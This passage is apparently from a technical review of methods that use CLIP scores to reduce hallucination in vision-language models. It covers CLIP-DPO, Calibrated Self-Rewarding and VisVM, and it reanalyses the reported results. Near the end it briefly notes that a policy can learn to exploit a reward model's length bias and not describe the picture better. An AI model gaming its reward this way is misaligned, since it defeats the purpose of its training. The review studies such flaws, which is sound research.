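An unrelated difference between the descriptions can make the result worse. If the false description ends with "a parked red car", the true word "parked" might raise its score to 29.5, and the pair would then pass the filter with the false description as the chosen response. By contrast, the scorer would usually give a lower rank to a caption that names a colour that isn't in the picture. For example, "a man in a green shirt beside a blue car" might score 25.2.

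The table shows what to expect from the raw score for each kind of error in a short caption. Unless otherwise noted, percentages show how often the scorer chose the correct caption from two.

| Kind of error | Expected behaviour of the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real object replaced by an absent one | Falls reliably | 94–96% (Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Absent object added | Usually falls, depending on the scorer | 78–92% (Hsieh and colleagues) |
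| Wrong attribute | Usually falls | 79–85% (Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Attributes swapped between objects | Barely changes | 50–56% on synthetic scenes (Koishigarina and colleagues); 62–73% on photographs (Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Wrong relation | Falls somewhat more often than it rises | 65–72% (Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Roles reversed ("the grass is eating the horse") | Barely changes | 59% on average (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) |
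| Wrong position | Close to random | 26–31% with four options (Kamath and colleagues (2023)) |
| Wrong number | Often misses, especially near the true number | 32% with nine options (*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*) |
| False denial ("there is no dog") | Stays high, often above a true denial | 3% with four options when a denial is the right answer (Alhamoud and colleagues) |
| No error, only different wording | Can move as much as it does for an error | Accuracy 12.9 points lower with a second true caption (Kamath and colleagues (2024)) |

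## Training on CLIP-ranked captions: CLIP-DPO

After finding that CLIP detected some of the planted errors LLaVA-1.5 had missed, Ouali and colleagues used a CLIP model to rank captions for a large pool of images. They then trained four vision-language models on the rankings: LLaVA-1.5 7B and the 1.7B, 3B and 7B versions of MobileVLM-v2, a family built for efficiency. All four date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

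### From images to preference pairs

The pipeline starts from MobileVLM-v2's own pool of 2.9 million fine-tuning images and has six steps:

1. MobileVLM-v2 models describe every image. Each model answers five different prompts, such as a request to identify the setting and note any people or objects.
2. A version of Mistral 7B, a language model that can't process images, takes these captions and writes two questions per image, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one.
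3. The ViT-H/14 DFN scorer computes the CLIP score of each caption and question against the image.
4. A filter removes captions that score below about 28, long captions, and questions that score below about 25.
5. For each image, the pipeline considers all pairs of remaining captions that are similar in length and more than about 2 points apart. It keeps the pair with the largest gap, with the higher-scoring caption as the chosen response.
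6. The policy trains on all the pairs for one epoch with ordinary DPO.

The paper's examples come from the 1.7B and 3B models. Each image had ten candidate captions if only those two models wrote them, or fifteen if the 7B model did too. The final dataset has 750,000 pairs, including 700,000 caption pairs. Each image can supply at most one caption pair, so about three quarters of the images supplied none.

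The other 50,000 pairs are questions with two answers. Mistral picks the right answer using only the captions. CLIP checks that the question and the right answer fit the image, but doesn't rank the two answers. For a picture of a market stall, "What is the central focus of the image?" scored 15.0, so the filter removed it as too generic. "What type of market is depicted in the image?" scored 26.7 and stayed. Its right answer, a fruit and vegetable market, scored 29.1 after a simple rule combined it with the question into a caption.

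### One photograph, step by step

The table follows the photograph of the black dog in the orange vest through the pipeline, with invented captions and scores.

| Caption | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a black dog in an orange vest standing on grass | 32.1 | Chosen |
| a brown dog in an orange vest standing on grass | 31.0 | Unused |
| a description of the dog and garden in 90 words | 30.2 | Removed as too long |
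| a black dog in an orange vest next to a ball | 29.9 | Unused |
| a dog in a vest standing beside a wooden fence | 28.9 | Rejected |
| a dog outdoors | 26.4 | Removed for its low score |

Three pairs of the remaining captions differ by more than 2 points, and the widest gap, 3.2, is between the accurate caption and the one with the fence. DPO then makes the accurate caption more probable relative to the fence caption. This provides some training signal against inventing a fence, but none about the dog's colour, because the brown-dog caption scored only 1.1 points below the black-dog one. The fence caption also omits both colours, so the pair rewards detail as well as accuracy.

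A real example in the paper has a similar ambiguity. The chosen caption is "An Apple computer with a laptop computer sitting on a desk" and the rejected one is "A laptop and a desktop computer are sitting on a desk". Both could describe the same desk, and the clearest difference is the brand name.

The minimum score of 28 applies to rejected captions too, so the chosen caption scores at least 30. This minimum may exclude captions with the most glaring errors from the rejected examples. The rule about similar length is easier to defend. *VaPR* (2025) also matches length, as well as style, within its preference pairs so that DPO learns from differences in content.

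Taking the widest gap also makes the 2-point threshold less strict than it looks. Suppose ten captions of an image are equally accurate, but differences in wording spread their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest and lowest scores would then differ by about 3.1 points on average, enough for the two captions to form a pair despite being equally accurate. This probably happens less often with real captions, given how few images supplied a pair, but choosing the highest and lowest scores will always favour captions whose scores are misleadingly high or low.

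Wide gaps in CLIP score may also be less useful for training. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) sorted 180,000 preference pairs, whose rejected responses came from deliberately induced errors, into four groups by the CLIP score gap between the two responses, and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on each group separately. On Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for invented objects, the original model made such an error in 54.7% of responses. Training on the group with the smallest gaps lowered this to 41.3%, while training on the group with the largest gaps lowered it only to 52.7%. The groups differed little in CHAIR on AMBER, with all scores between 5.1 and 5.4.

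Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning too much from easy pairs. Their finding doesn't mean that CLIP-DPO should use small gaps. The labels in their dataset came from how the pairs were made, but CLIP-DPO's labels come from the CLIP ranking, which becomes less reliable as the gap shrinks.

### Results on AMBER

The table gives each policy's results before and after training. F1 is for the yes-or-no questions, and the second column is the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object.

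| Policy | CHAIR | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage | F1 | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 → 3.7 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 82.9 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 → 4.2 | 8.9 → 10.8 | 39.6 → 38.9 | 66.5 → 74.9 | 81.4 → 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 → 4.7 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 76.7 → 80.3 | 86.0 → 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 10.1 | 38.9 → 38.0 | 74.1 → 80.5 | 84.9 → 88.3 |

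After training, LLaVA invented less than half as many objects in its descriptions, while the number of real objects it mentioned fell by only about 6%. These figures come from a rough calculation. For every 100 objects that the annotators listed, the original model mentioned 51 and invented about 4.3 others, and the trained model mentioned about 48 and invented about 1.8. Ouali and colleagues don't report response lengths, so shorter answers may account for some of both drops.

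The MobileVLM models' descriptions hardly changed. The 1.7B model got slightly worse on CHAIR, coverage and the share of descriptions with an invented object. The 3B model mentioned more of the real objects, but more of its descriptions contained an invented object.

Their AMBER scores still rose because the score averages 100 − CHAIR with F1. A change in either part therefore counts for half:

| Policy | From descriptions | From yes-or-no questions | Total |
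|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +2.05 | +4.10 | +6.15 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | −0.20 | +4.20 | +4.00 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | +0.05 | +1.80 | +1.85 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | +0.20 | +3.20 | +3.40 |

Rounding explains the small differences from the AMBER scores above. The yes-or-no questions account for two thirds of LLaVA's gain and nearly all of the gain for the MobileVLM models.

The paper's text overstates the results in its table. The text gives LLaVA's gain in AMBER score as 7.8, but the table gives 6.1. This may be a copying error, since the original LLaVA's CHAIR is also 7.8. The text also says that the trained LLaVA outperforms Qwen-VL and matches GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In the table, Qwen-VL is ahead by 0.1 and GPT-4V by 1.8, and GPT-4V's coverage is 67.1%.

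The LLaVA baseline seems sound. Its row is identical to the one Wang and colleagues published with the benchmark, so Ouali and colleagues probably copied it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested the original model and got results close to the published ones: a CHAIR of 7.7, invented objects in 34.7% of descriptions, and coverage of 51.6%.

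The comparison with HA-DPO, the GPT-4-based method of Zhao and colleagues, is much less reliable. The CLIP-DPO paper reports that HA-DPO reduces the share of LLaVA's descriptions with an invented object to 19.7% and cuts coverage to 33.6%. When Yang and colleagues tested the released HA-DPO model, they got 35.6% and 52.1%, almost the same as for LLaVA without HA-DPO.

### More correct answers, or more "no" answers?

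F1 on AMBER rewards correct "no" answers. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that "no" is the right answer to about 66% of the questions, so a policy can raise its F1 just by answering "no" more often.

The same figures reveal how a policy did on the remaining 34%, where the right answer is "yes". After CLIP-DPO, LLaVA correctly said "no" to 81.5% of the "no" questions, which is 54% of all questions. Its precision was 84.4%, meaning that 84.4% of its "no" answers were right, so it must have wrongly said "no" to another 10% of all questions. That is nearly a third of the "yes" questions. Repeating the calculation for each policy gives these percentages of correct answers:

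| Policy | Right answer is "no" | Right answer is "yes" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 62 → 82 | 91 → 70 | 77 → 76 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 52 → 65 | 92 → 84 | 72 → 74 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 66 → 72 | 89 → 86 | 77 → 79 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 61 → 71 | 94 → 90 | 77 → 80 |

LLaVA became much more likely to answer "no", but no better at telling true statements from false ones. The right answer to all of AMBER's existence questions is "no", so the "yes" questions are about attributes and relations. LLaVA now wrongly answers "no" to about 30% of these, up from 9%. The MobileVLM models also moved towards "no", but their average accuracy improved by 2 to 3 points, so they got somewhat better at AMBER's questions.

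The POPE results support this reading. POPE's questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, so a model gains little by shifting towards "no". LLaVA's score went from 85.9 to 85.8, and no MobileVLM model's score changed by more than 0.6. On balance, LLaVA's real gain from CLIP-DPO is in its descriptions, while the smaller models gained only on yes-or-no questions.

### Costs and gains on other tasks

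CLIP-DPO made LLaVA slightly worse on several general benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.3% on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs, and from 58.2% to 56.4% on TextVQA, which requires reading printed text. Accuracy rose by less than a point on ScienceQA and MMBench. The average over six benchmarks, including POPE, fell from 68.8 to 67.9.

MobileVLM-v2 1.7B fell from 52.1% to 47.8% on TextVQA but improved on ScienceQA. The averages for the two larger MobileVLM models rose slightly. The losses are modest, but the paper's claim that performance on standard benchmarks is "preserved" slightly overstates the results for reading text.

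The most consistent gains are in image classification. The policy captions the main object in an image, and SigLIP's text encoder finds the class name most similar to that caption. Ouali and colleagues report that LLaVA's average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 40.0% to 47.4%, but the nine scores listed for the original model average 41.5%, which makes the gain about 6 points. All three MobileVLM models also improved, and the 7B version went from 11.5% to 35.8% on a dataset of flower species.

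LLaVA gained most on fine-grained classes. Its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.8% on pet breeds, but only from 82.7% to 84.8% on Caltech-101, a set of varied object categories. The training may have taught the policies to name a breed instead of writing "a dog", since a specific and correct name tends to raise a CLIP score.

However, the measurement is not independent of the training. CLIP-DPO trains a policy to write captions that a contrastive model scores highly, and another contrastive model then classifies those captions. Ouali and colleagues chose SigLIP as the classifier because it comes from a different model family than their scorer. This reduces the problem, but both models were trained to match images with web captions and may give high scores to similar wording. Some of the gain must still be real, because a caption with the wrong breed would usually lead to the wrong class. Having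 the policy pick a class name from a list would remove the second contrastive model from the test.

### The choice of scorer

Ouali and colleagues repeated the training of MobileVLM-v2 1.7B with three other scorers to see how much the scorer matters. The third column is the average over the six general benchmarks.

| Scorer | AMBER score | General benchmarks | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 81.4 | 64.2 | 35.8 |
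| ViT-H/14 DFN | 85.3 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 63.2 | 43.9 |
| ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B | 84.3 | 63.7 | 44.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 42.3 |

(The original policy's classification average comes from its nine individual scores, because the paper's own average of 33.9 doesn't match them.)

Training with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the scorer lowered the policy's AMBER score. The paper takes this as a sign that a powerful scorer is important. Scorer size alone can't explain the drop, because SigLIP-L/16 is about as large as ViT-L/14 and did almost as well as the much larger DFN model. The scorers' ability to detect invented objects fits the result better, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did clearly worse than the LAION ViT-H/14 on SugarCrepe's added objects and worse than the best SigLIP model on OHD-Caps.

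Another possible cause is overlap between the scorer and the policy. MobileVLM-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 both use a higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their vision encoder. A scorer with nearly the same image encoder as the policy will tend to miss the same visual details, so its rankings give the policy less new information.

The score thresholds could also explain the different results. Thresholds of 28 and 2 suit the DFN model, but other scorers may give the same captions generally higher or lower scores. The paper doesn't say whether the thresholds changed with the scorer. If they didn't, the runs differed in how many pairs they used and which images those pairs came from, as well as in the ranking.

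The classification results weaken one of the paper's arguments. Ouali and colleagues blame hallucination on a weak link between a policy's text and the image, and they present better classification as evidence of a stronger link. But training with ViT-L/14 improved classification by more than 6 points while the AMBER score fell, so a policy can get better at naming the main object without hallucinating less.

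The differences among the other three scorers are too small to rank them, since each result seems to come from a single run. Other settings matter more. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the AMBER score from 85.3 to 83.3, which erased half of the improvement over the original policy. Four alternative loss functions scored between 83.1 and 83.6 in the settings where the comparison was readable, so plain DPO with a small β did best.

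Qiu and colleagues also found that a larger scorer wasn't consistently better. They used CLIP only to weight existing preference pairs, in combination with a vision-language model's own likelihoods. Replacing ViT-L/14 with an 8-billion-parameter CLIP model raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR from 4.3 to 4.9 when LLaVA-1.5 supplied the likelihoods, but lowered it from 4.6 to 4.3 when the newer LLaVA-OneVision did. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 also did no obvious harm when used only for weighting.

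### The ranking or the captions?

The paper's introduction describes CLIP-DPO as ranking the policy's own captions, and the abstract claims that it needs no additional data or other vision-language models. For LLaVA, this conflicts with the method section, which uses captions generated by MobileVLM-v2 models. Many of the images must also have been new to LLaVA, because the pool contains 2.9 million images, while Yang and colleagues put LLaVA's training data at 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples.

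The MobileVLM models hallucinate much less than LLaVA does. Before any CLIP-DPO training, about 10% of their descriptions on AMBER contained an invented object, compared with 36.4% of LLaVA's. They also mentioned fewer of the real objects, about 39% against 51%. Training moved LLaVA towards them on both measures, closing about three quarters of the gap in invented objects and a quarter of the gap in real objects mentioned. Part of this change may come from LLaVA learning to describe images as MobileVLM does, rather than from CLIP's ranking.

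Better captions can help even without a ranking. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on 4,800 examples with reference answers and GPT-4V's corrections of LLaVA's own answers. They used supervised training, with no rejected responses. The share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 34.7% to 23.2%, and coverage rose slightly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly argues that in DPO, the quality of the chosen responses limits what the policy can learn, and the quality of the rejected ones often matters less.

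However, there are good reasons to doubt that this accounts for all of LLaVA's improvement. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and both captions in each CLIP-DPO pair come from MobileVLM models. At the start of training, swapping the chosen and rejected labels exactly reverses the update. If the labels were random, these first updates would cancel on average and would not directly reinforce any style the two captions share. LLaVA would learn a MobileVLM habit from DPO only if that habit were more common in the chosen captions than in the rejected ones, which could happen if, say, CLIP usually scored one MobileVLM model's captions higher than another's.

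Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO is poor at teaching a policy text it would rarely write itself. When they trained on GPT-4V's corrections with DPO alone, the policy's probability of writing those corrections hardly changed. LLaVA may be more likely to write MobileVLM's short captions than GPT-4V's corrections, especially since the LLaVA and MobileVLM families share a vision encoder, but the same problem would weaken any direct imitation of those captions.

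Ranking can also be valuable when the responses are unremarkable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment with text-only models in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on pairs from weaker models, with a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses. It did as well as the same model trained on pairs from a recipe that used much stronger models. It learned largely from the difference in quality within each pair. CLIP-DPO could work the same way, provided CLIP usually ranks the better caption first.

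The paper's best evidence that the ranking matters is its scorer ablation, where changing the scorer moved the AMBER score by up to 5.5 points. But all the ablations used MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, whose descriptions did not improve even with the best scorer. LLaVA's descriptions did improve, but Ouali and colleagues trained it with only one scorer and never with randomly labelled pairs. Two more LLaVA runs would help separate the explanations: DPO on the same pairs with random labels, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen captions alone.

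## Mixing the CLIP score with the model's own confidence: Calibrated Self-Rewarding

CLIP-DPO trained LLaVA-1.5 on captions that other models had written. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) instead uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. Zhou and colleagues ranked LLaVA-1.5's responses by a mixture of the CLIP score and the probability LLaVA assigned to its own text, trained the model to prefer the best response to the worst, and then repeated the process with the updated model. They tested CSR on LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and on Vila 7B, all released in 2023 and far weaker than current models.

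They argue for on-policy data because bad responses written by GPT-4 are too easy to distinguish from good ones, which leaves the model less to learn. In a check on 500 samples, LLaVA assigned similar probabilities to its own good and bad responses, while bad responses edited by GPT-4 were easier to separate from the good ones.

### Building responses one sentence at a time

A single false detail in a long description barely changes its CLIP score, and text beyond CLIP's 77-token limit doesn't change it at all. CSR avoids both problems by scoring each sentence separately and limiting new text to 74 tokens at a time. The procedure has five steps:

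1. The policy writes several candidate first sentences for an image and prompt. A penalty on shared wording keeps the candidates different from one another.
2. Each sentence receives a reward, which combines its CLIP score with its probability.
3. The search keeps the k sentences with the highest rewards and the k with the lowest, and the policy continues from each of them.
4. Once the responses are complete, each one's total is the sum of its sentence rewards. The response with the highest total becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.
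5. DPO trains the policy on one such pair per prompt, with the previous round's policy as the reference model. The next round uses the same images and prompts.

The reward for a sentence s is

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

R_I is the CLIP score on the usual scale of 100 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero. R_T is the policy's confidence, the product of the probabilities it gave to each token in the sentence. λ is 0.9 in the main experiments.

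The prompts were about 13,000 description requests and reasoning questions from LLaVA's instruction data. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for the 7B model and 5 hours for the 13B model on a single GPU.

A two-sentence response about the black dog in the orange vest can serve as an example. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the probability of the second sentence doesn't depend on the first.

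| Position | Sentence | CLIP score | Probability | Reward (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A black dog in an orange vest stands on grass. | 30.0 | 0.03 | 27.00 |
| First | A dog is standing outdoors. | 25.0 | 0.20 | 22.52 |
| Second | The grass is short and green. | 23.0 | 0.05 | 20.71 |
| Second | A small orange ball lies near its feet. | 21.0 | 0.04 | 18.90 |

The chosen response combines the black dog with the green grass and totals 47.7. The rejected response combines the dog outdoors with the invented ball and totals 41.4.

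*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that the hallucinated part of a response is often small and the rest faithful, which makes rewards for single sentences appealing. But CSR uses its sentence rewards only to build and rank responses. DPO then receives one label for each whole response, so in this example it makes the true sentence "A dog is standing outdoors" less likely along with the false one about the ball.

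### Two scores on different scales

As printed, the formula gives the policy's confidence almost no influence. The CLIP score of a sentence is usually between 20 and 30, but the sentence's probability can't exceed 1 and shrinks with every token. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a confidence of only 0.01. Even when λ is 0.1, the dog example has the same chosen and rejected responses as before, with totals of 5.4 and 4.8. Changing λ from 0.1 to 0.9 should therefore have made little difference to training, yet in the experiments it cut CHAIR_S, the share of captions with an invented object, from 40.8% to 21.0%.

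The rewards Zhou and colleagues report don't fit the formula either. In the first round, the chosen responses averaged 0.489 and the rejected ones 0.455, whereas the formula would give totals in the tens. Zhou and colleagues must have rescaled something, but the paper doesn't describe how.

Using the plain cosine for the CLIP term, 0.30 instead of 30.0, would explain why λ matters. At λ = 0.9, the two responses about the dog would keep their order, with totals of 0.49 and 0.44. At λ = 0.1, their order would reverse because the policy assigns such a high probability to "A dog is standing outdoors." That sentence would then appear in the chosen response along with the green grass, and the accurate sentence about the black dog would appear in the rejected one.

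The plain cosine doesn't quite explain the reported rewards, though. LLaVA's actual responses average about 80 words, perhaps three to five sentences, so the totals would be between 0.7 and 1.2. Multiplying the cosine by 2.5, as CLIPScore does, and then averaging over sentences would also give roughly 0.5. Anyone reproducing CSR should check the code instead of relying on the printed formula. The 13B model released by charlesdj, *CSR_LLaVA_1.5_13b_1Iteration*, comes with a sampling script.

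### Results over several rounds

The table gives CHAIR_S on 500 COCO photographs, so one point corresponds to five captions. It also gives the average response length, presumably in words.

| Policy and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIR_S | 48.8 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, length | 89 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 81 | 82 |
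| LLaVA-1.5 13B, CHAIR_S | 48.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, length | 90 | 99 | 105 | 108 | 112 | 102 |
| Vila 7B, CHAIR_S | 31.0 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | – | – |

The main results are from after three rounds. The first round accounted for four fifths of the 7B model's improvement over those rounds and three fifths of the 13B model's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later rounds offer harder and more useful pairs, because the chosen and rejected responses become more alike. Their reward figures support this only for the second round, when the average reward gap between the two fell from 0.033 to 0.025, and the gap barely changed after that.

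Vila's 3-point improvement amounts to 15 captions, which could easily be chance. Vila improved more on general tests, rising from 34.9 to 39.8 on MM-Vet, which combines several visual skills, and from 57.8 to 62.7 on questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. All three policies gained between 1 and 2 points on POPE. LLaVA 7B also rose slightly on GQA, from 62.0% to 62.3%, whereas CLIP-DPO had lowered accuracy there.

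A later test found that CSR reduced hallucination much less. *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mainly presents another way of using CLIP scores, but its 2025 supplement compares that method with the CSR version of LLaVA-1.5 7B. There, CSR lowered CHAIR_S from 46.2% to 35.2%, which is better than HA-DPO's 43.6% but far from the earlier 21.0%. Random variation among samples of 500 photographs can hardly explain the 14-point difference. The prompts or length limits may have differed. Bias against CSR is unlikely, since the two papers share an author.

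The supplement also reports coverage on AMBER, which Zhou and colleagues don't. Coverage fell from 49.7% to 44.3%, so the trained model mentioned about a tenth fewer of the objects in the images. Some of CSR's lower hallucination rate therefore comes from describing less of each image.

### How much CLIP contributes

Zhou and colleagues compared CSR with a self-rewarding baseline that doesn't use CLIP. LLaVA writes two responses to each prompt, is prompted again to pick the better one, and is then trained on its choices with DPO. This lowered CHAIR_S from 48.8% to 24.0% at 7B, which is 89% of CSR's improvement, and from 48.3% to 37.0% at 13B, which is 56% of CSR's improvement. CSR's remaining advantage at 7B is only 15 captions and could be chance, but its 9-point advantage at 13B is probably real.

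*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that these models are more accurate when they check a statement than when they write freely. When a model chooses between its own answers, its judgment can therefore add information that helps correct hallucinations, even without a second model.

The ablations look more favourable to CLIP. The next table combines their results with the λ sweep for the 7B model. The average covers twelve benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues divided the two scores with much larger ranges by 16 and 4, and subtracted the two CHAIR scores from 100 so that higher is always better. The averages for the three λ values and the self-rewarding baseline are calculated from the paper's individual scores using the same rule.

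| How the responses are ranked | Average score | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.6 | 48.8 |
| Confidence only | 68.5 | not reported |
| Mixture, λ = 0.1 | 69.3 | 40.8 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 70.8 | 28.2 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.9 | 72.1 | 21.0 |
| CLIP score only | 67.5 | not reported |
| LLaVA's own choice between two responses | 70.3 | 24.0 |

In the paper's ablation, the full method averages 72.39 at 7B. The individual scores show that this is the average after five rounds; after three rounds it was 72.09. At 13B, the full method averages 71.95 after three rounds, compared with 68.12 for confidence alone, 69.23 for CLIP alone and 68.08 with no training. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds for the confidence-only and CLIP-only runs.

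CSR with a small CLIP component (λ = 0.1) had a CHAIR_S of 40.8%, while the self-rewarding baseline reached 24.0% without CLIP. This gap is consistent with CLIP scores reducing hallucination, because the baseline is not equivalent to CSR with λ set to zero. In the baseline, LLaVA compares two finished responses, whereas CSR's confidence term only measures how probable each sentence was.

Probability is a poor test of truth in this setting. A policy that invents a fork beside the broccoli does so because it gives "fork" a high probability, so ranking by confidence can reward the errors that training is supposed to remove. This ranking also favours short, vague sentences, because every extra token lowers a sentence's probability. The λ sweep is good evidence that the CLIP score is a better measure of hallucination than sentence probability, but it doesn't establish that CLIP is better than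 asking LLaVA to compare two responses.

The steep fall from λ = 0.9 to CLIP alone is harder to explain. Removing the remaining 0.1 weight on confidence eliminated 4.6 of the 5.5 points gained. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two scores complement each other, which fits their Theorem 5.1 only loosely, since the theorem establishes only that some weight on CLIP helps. A little weight on confidence might well exclude awkward sentences that CLIP overrates, but a drop this sharp suggests that something else changed too. Fewer rounds can't be the whole reason, because the full method already averaged 71.0 after one round.

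The best available estimate of CLIP's contribution is probably the difference between CSR and the self-rewarding baseline. On the average score, CSR beats that baseline by 1.8 points at 7B, out of a total gain of 5.5, and by 2.5 points at 13B, out of a total gain of 3.9. But the two methods also generate candidates differently, since the baseline samples two whole responses and CSR searches sentence by sentence. A clean test would use both scoring methods on the same candidates.

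### Whether longer answers win

CSR adds up sentence rewards that are never negative, so an extra sentence can only raise a response's total. If the policy added the false sentence about the ball to the chosen description of the dog, the description's total would rise from 47.7 to 66.6, or from 0.49 to 0.68 with plain cosines. With a true sum, the response with the most sentences would usually score highest, even if its last sentences were inaccurate. Averaging over sentences would remove the advantage of length.

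The 13B LLaVA model's responses grew from 90 to 108 words over three rounds, as expected if the reward gave a bonus for length, but the 7B model's shrank from 89 to 83. Any such bonus may have had little or no effect because the candidates for each prompt had similar numbers of sentences, or because the code averaged the rewards. Averaging would also help explain why the rewards were near 0.5.

The 13B model's lower CHAIR_S is more impressive because its responses were longer, and longer descriptions normally contain more invented objects. The 7B model's responses became only 6% shorter, which is too little to explain most of the change.

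However, word counts may not reveal a change in content. The trained 13B model, for example, ends its description of a zoo visit by calling the visit a "memorable and educational experience". Sentences like this add words but no objects that CHAIR could mark as wrong. *CapRL* (2025) describes a related problem, in which existing reward models can favour long or short captions and a policy learns to exploit that bias instead of describing the picture better.

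### Using CLIP while the model writes

CLIP can also choose sentences while a model writes its answer, without any training. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a model write six candidates for each sentence, kept the one with the highest CLIP score, and continued from there. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, this lowered CHAIR_S from 46.2% to 32.2% and raised coverage from 49.7% to 52.4%. The model trained with CSR did worse on both measures in the same comparison, at 35.2% and 44.3%. Choosing sentences this way takes more compute for every answer, but CLIP's sentence scores were evidently useful enough to reduce errors without reducing detail.

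Picking the best sentence at each step can still lead the policy into trouble later. For a photograph of a rainy street, the highest CLIP score among three first sentences, 0.262, went to the bland statement that there was an intersection with traffic lights. The main proposal of Wang, Yang and colleagues, the Vision Value Model (VisVM), tries to predict what will follow. It is a copy of the policy that outputs a single number V, trained so that

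$$V(\text{sentence}) \approx \text{CLIP score} + 0.9 \times V(\text{next sentence})$$

The training data consisted of 378,000 pairs of consecutive sentences from the policy's own descriptions of 9,215 COCO photographs. A sentence therefore gets a high value if the policy tends to follow it with sentences that also match the image.

A plain sum would again reward length, but VisVM's training rule has no term for the end of a description. If every sentence scored 0.25 forever, the value would be 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5. The values in the rainy-street example are all between 2.24 and 2.27, which suggests that VisVM mostly predicts the average quality of the remaining sentences rather than how many there will be.

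The table compares ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with both kinds of guidance. The policies date from 2024. Each cell gives CHAIR_S, then coverage on AMBER.

| Policy | Ordinary writing | CLIP guidance | VisVM guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 32.4 / 63.9 | 28.4 / 66.1 | 26.2 / 66.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 35.0 / 74.5 | 29.4 / 75.5 | 27.0 / 76.2 |
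| Qwen2-VL 7B | 30.8 / 69.4 | 27.3 / 70.2 | 24.5 / 73.5 |

The differences for any one model are modest for a test on 500 photographs, but both measures improved on all three policies. More candidates per sentence also helped, with CHAIR_S falling steadily as the number rose from 2 to 16. VisVM with 8 candidates matched CLIP with 16. In a blind comparison of 200 descriptions by LLaVA-Next, people preferred VisVM's version 62% of the time and CLIP's 31%.

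Wang, Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies to imitate 9,215 guided descriptions, without rejected responses or DPO. For comparison, they did the same with descriptions from ordinary writing, and with GPT-4o's choice of the best of 30 complete descriptions. The table shows CHAIR_S after training.

| Source of the descriptions | LLaVA-Next 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.4 | 30.8 |
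| Ordinary writing | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o's choice of 30 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| CLIP guidance | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| VisVM guidance | 22.6 | 21.4 |

Training on the model's ordinary descriptions changed almost nothing, so the improvement from CLIP guidance can't be due to fine-tuning alone. This is better evidence for CLIP than the CSR ablations, although a random choice among the six candidates would have been a closer control. The paper doesn't report coverage after this training, so the trained models may also have described less of each image. On MMHal, a set of questions designed to elicit hallucinations, LLaVA-Next's hallucination rate fell only from 52% to 50% with CLIP-guided data.

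### A scorer with the policy's own vision encoder

CSR deliberately takes its scores from the CLIP model whose vision encoder LLaVA already uses. VisVM follows the same principle, using CLIP for LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL, and SigLIP for LLaVA-OneVision. This keeps costs down and supports describing these methods as self-improvement, but it also raises the question of what information such a scorer can add that the policy lacks.

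The CLIP score can't supply visual detail that LLaVA lacks, because it depends on a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA receives a vector for each patch. It can add what CLIP's text encoder has learned about how words match image features, which could help if LLaVA's language model is overriding what the picture shows.

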